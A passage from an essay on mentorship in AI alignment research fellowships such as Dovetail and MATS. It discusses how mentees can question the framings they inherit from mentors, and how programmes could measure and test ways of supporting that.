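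Alex Altair leads Dovetail, a small group that works on agent foundations, and describes its first fellowship in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). He wanted one research agenda to define the group, and he turned down some applicants because their interests were too far from his. He accepted 3 of 14, and a fourth fellow came from an earlier project. Getting everyone up to speed took about three months, and he didn't think they had any results by then. He also admitted that his self-confidence sometimes leads easily influenced people to follow his suggestions, even though he tells them he may not be very skilled.

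Dovetail's next fellowship, in 2025, offered ten weeks with a possible extension to a year. Fellows could propose their own projects within the group's research programme, and the extension depended partly on how well their interests fitted its agenda. A fellow who decides during the ten weeks that the agenda rests on a mistake therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Dovetail can't be expected to pay for work outside its agenda, but it could decide on extensions before asking fellows what they doubt. One of its suggested projects also makes examining a framing part of the research, since the fellow would work out when descriptions of an agent in terms of utility and reward are compatible.

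Mentors in the autumn 2026 theory track at MATS choose projects in different ways. Abram Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", aims to agree on a topic with each fellow by week 2. The singular learning theory mentors suggest several options. Lee Sharkey, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, won't assign a direction because he thinks good research depends on the fellow's own motivation, but he would like projects to at least draw on his current method. The mentor of a stream on collective intelligence asks applicants for their own proposals, lets them change direction later, and looks for people to learn from.

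Choosing a topic early leaves more time for research but less for questioning the topic. Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to see how the concepts of agent foundations relate to the field's research problems. A fellow who commits to a topic in week 2 is mostly relying on the mentor's judgment of what matters.

### Choices for a single mentor

Mentors can begin without waiting for a programme to change, by writing a page that declares their framings. It could list the assumptions behind their work, where they learned them and who disagrees. Kosoy did part of this in her advertisement when she said that she considers her agenda the last best chance of solving the technical problem. Writing the page takes an hour or two. It will leave out any assumptions the mentor hasn't noticed making, and a confident declaration may persuade mentees when the mentor only meant to warn them.

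Wentworth tried to make the boundary between his views and his mentees' explicit. In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen MATS participants, who spent two days learning to predict his reactions and a third learning to predict Yudkowsky's. In the comments on *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth (2022) explains that he described this as training a "shoulder John" so that participants would keep his model separate from their own. He recalls disagreeing with one participant, who replied that their "John model" had said the same thing.

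Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought the field had probably suffered, on average, from too many people training "shoulder Eliezers" and thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth conceded that his example was not quite direct evidence that participants kept their own concepts, because they could have rejected his verdicts while asking only the questions he would ask. The exercise also took a lot of effort, and he doesn't think most groups should copy it.

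Assigning a critic's text takes less time, only a few hours of reading and a conversation. The main risk is that the mentor picks a weak critic, so it is better to let someone from the rival lineage choose the text. The mentee should read it early enough for it to affect their choice of project.

Adding a second mentor from another lineage takes more time. Of the MATS mentors surveyed in winter 2023–24, 95% said that taking one more scholar would have slowed their own projects. But meeting for an hour every two weeks takes only five hours over a ten-week fellowship, and it lets the mentee talk regularly to someone who doesn't take the first mentor's assumptions for granted. That is the reason to have a second mentor, since the studies of protégés are weak evidence that dissimilar mentors help a career. Beginners can lose weeks trying to satisfy two people, so the mentors should agree that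 the first advises on the project and the second questions its assumptions.

Mentors find it hardest to let a mentee pursue an idea they would dismiss. Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of training an AI to help align AI, which he considers a bad idea. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed, describing these ideas as whole research topics that are not yet solutions. Two experienced mentors could therefore give the same newcomer opposite advice. Wentworth also guesses that most newcomers take about five years to reach something plausibly useful. He thinks his summer programme saved the median participant about three of those years, though he calls this a tentative, subjective impression.

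The statistician Radford Neal saw a danger in such advice. He imagined a mentor explaining why each of a newcomer's ideas won't work, until the newcomer proposes something nobody has thought of. But the mentor may have been wrong about the second idea, and Neal doubted that a newcomer used to the mentor's dismissals would notice. He thought it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than in a conversation with one's mentor.

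Wentworth replied that he doesn't teach that way. He gives mentees very little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to get used to deferring to him, and he would rather they look for flaws in their own plans with peers. This keeps the mentor's authority out of the conversation, though peers who all learned from the same mentor may miss the same flaws.

Neal's suggestion is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it. With a written dismissal, the mentee doesn't have to respond immediately, but also can't ask follow-up questions while reading. A mentor could write half a page on why the idea will fail, mark the step they are least sure of, and give the mentee a week to reply in writing before they discuss it. If the mentee still believes in the idea, the two could agree on two weeks of work and on what result would count as failure.

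A mentee who spends two weeks examining a mentor's framing uses a fifth of a ten-week fellowship, and will often find that the mentor was right. The mentee bears most of that loss, while the whole field benefits if the mentee finds a mistake. A programme that wants mentees to take this risk could extend their fellowships by two weeks.

### How a programme could measure success

Programmes already have several measures of success, but none of them shows whether mentees have examined what they inherited.

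| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | MATS scholars in winter 2023–24 rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 | People can enjoy learning from a mentor who is wrong |
| Mentors' assessments | Mentors in that programme thought 77% of the scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year | A mentor may mistake agreement for ability |
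| New agendas | Refine's 0 out of 5 | They are too rare to count in a small cohort, and may be bad |
| Changes of project | Wentworth's suggestion to the organisers of a planned research hub | People can switch projects without changing their framing |

Wentworth suggested the last measure because people who switch projects have often changed their minds about the underlying problem. He warned that it would stop working if people switched just to score well.

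A programme could ask each mentee, at the start and at the end, to name the assumption their project most depends on, give the best objection to it, and say what would make them drop it. Researchers from a rival lineage could grade the answers without knowing which were written at the end. This would be better than counting how many mentees reject their mentor's framing, since some framings are worth keeping and a mentee who keeps one can score as well as one who drops it. The ideological Turing test would be a useful second measure.

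A good score at the end still wouldn't show which part of the programme had helped. No programme appears to have published a controlled comparison of ways to train alignment theorists. A reader asked Shimi in 2022 whether other programmes had statistics like his, and he knew of none.

MATS could run such a comparison by drawing lots to decide which streams get a second mentor from another lineage. It would have to assign whole streams, because fellows who share an office would tell each other what the second mentor said. But people in the same stream tend to give similar answers, so each one adds less information. If every stream has three fellows whose answers have a correlation of 0.3, a cohort of 63, the size of the winter 2023–24 cohort, gives as much information as 63/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 39, independent people. The admissions lottery proposed earlier needed about 200 people. To detect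 an effect of the same size here, MATS would need about 320 fellows, or five such cohorts. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could have an answer in less than two years.
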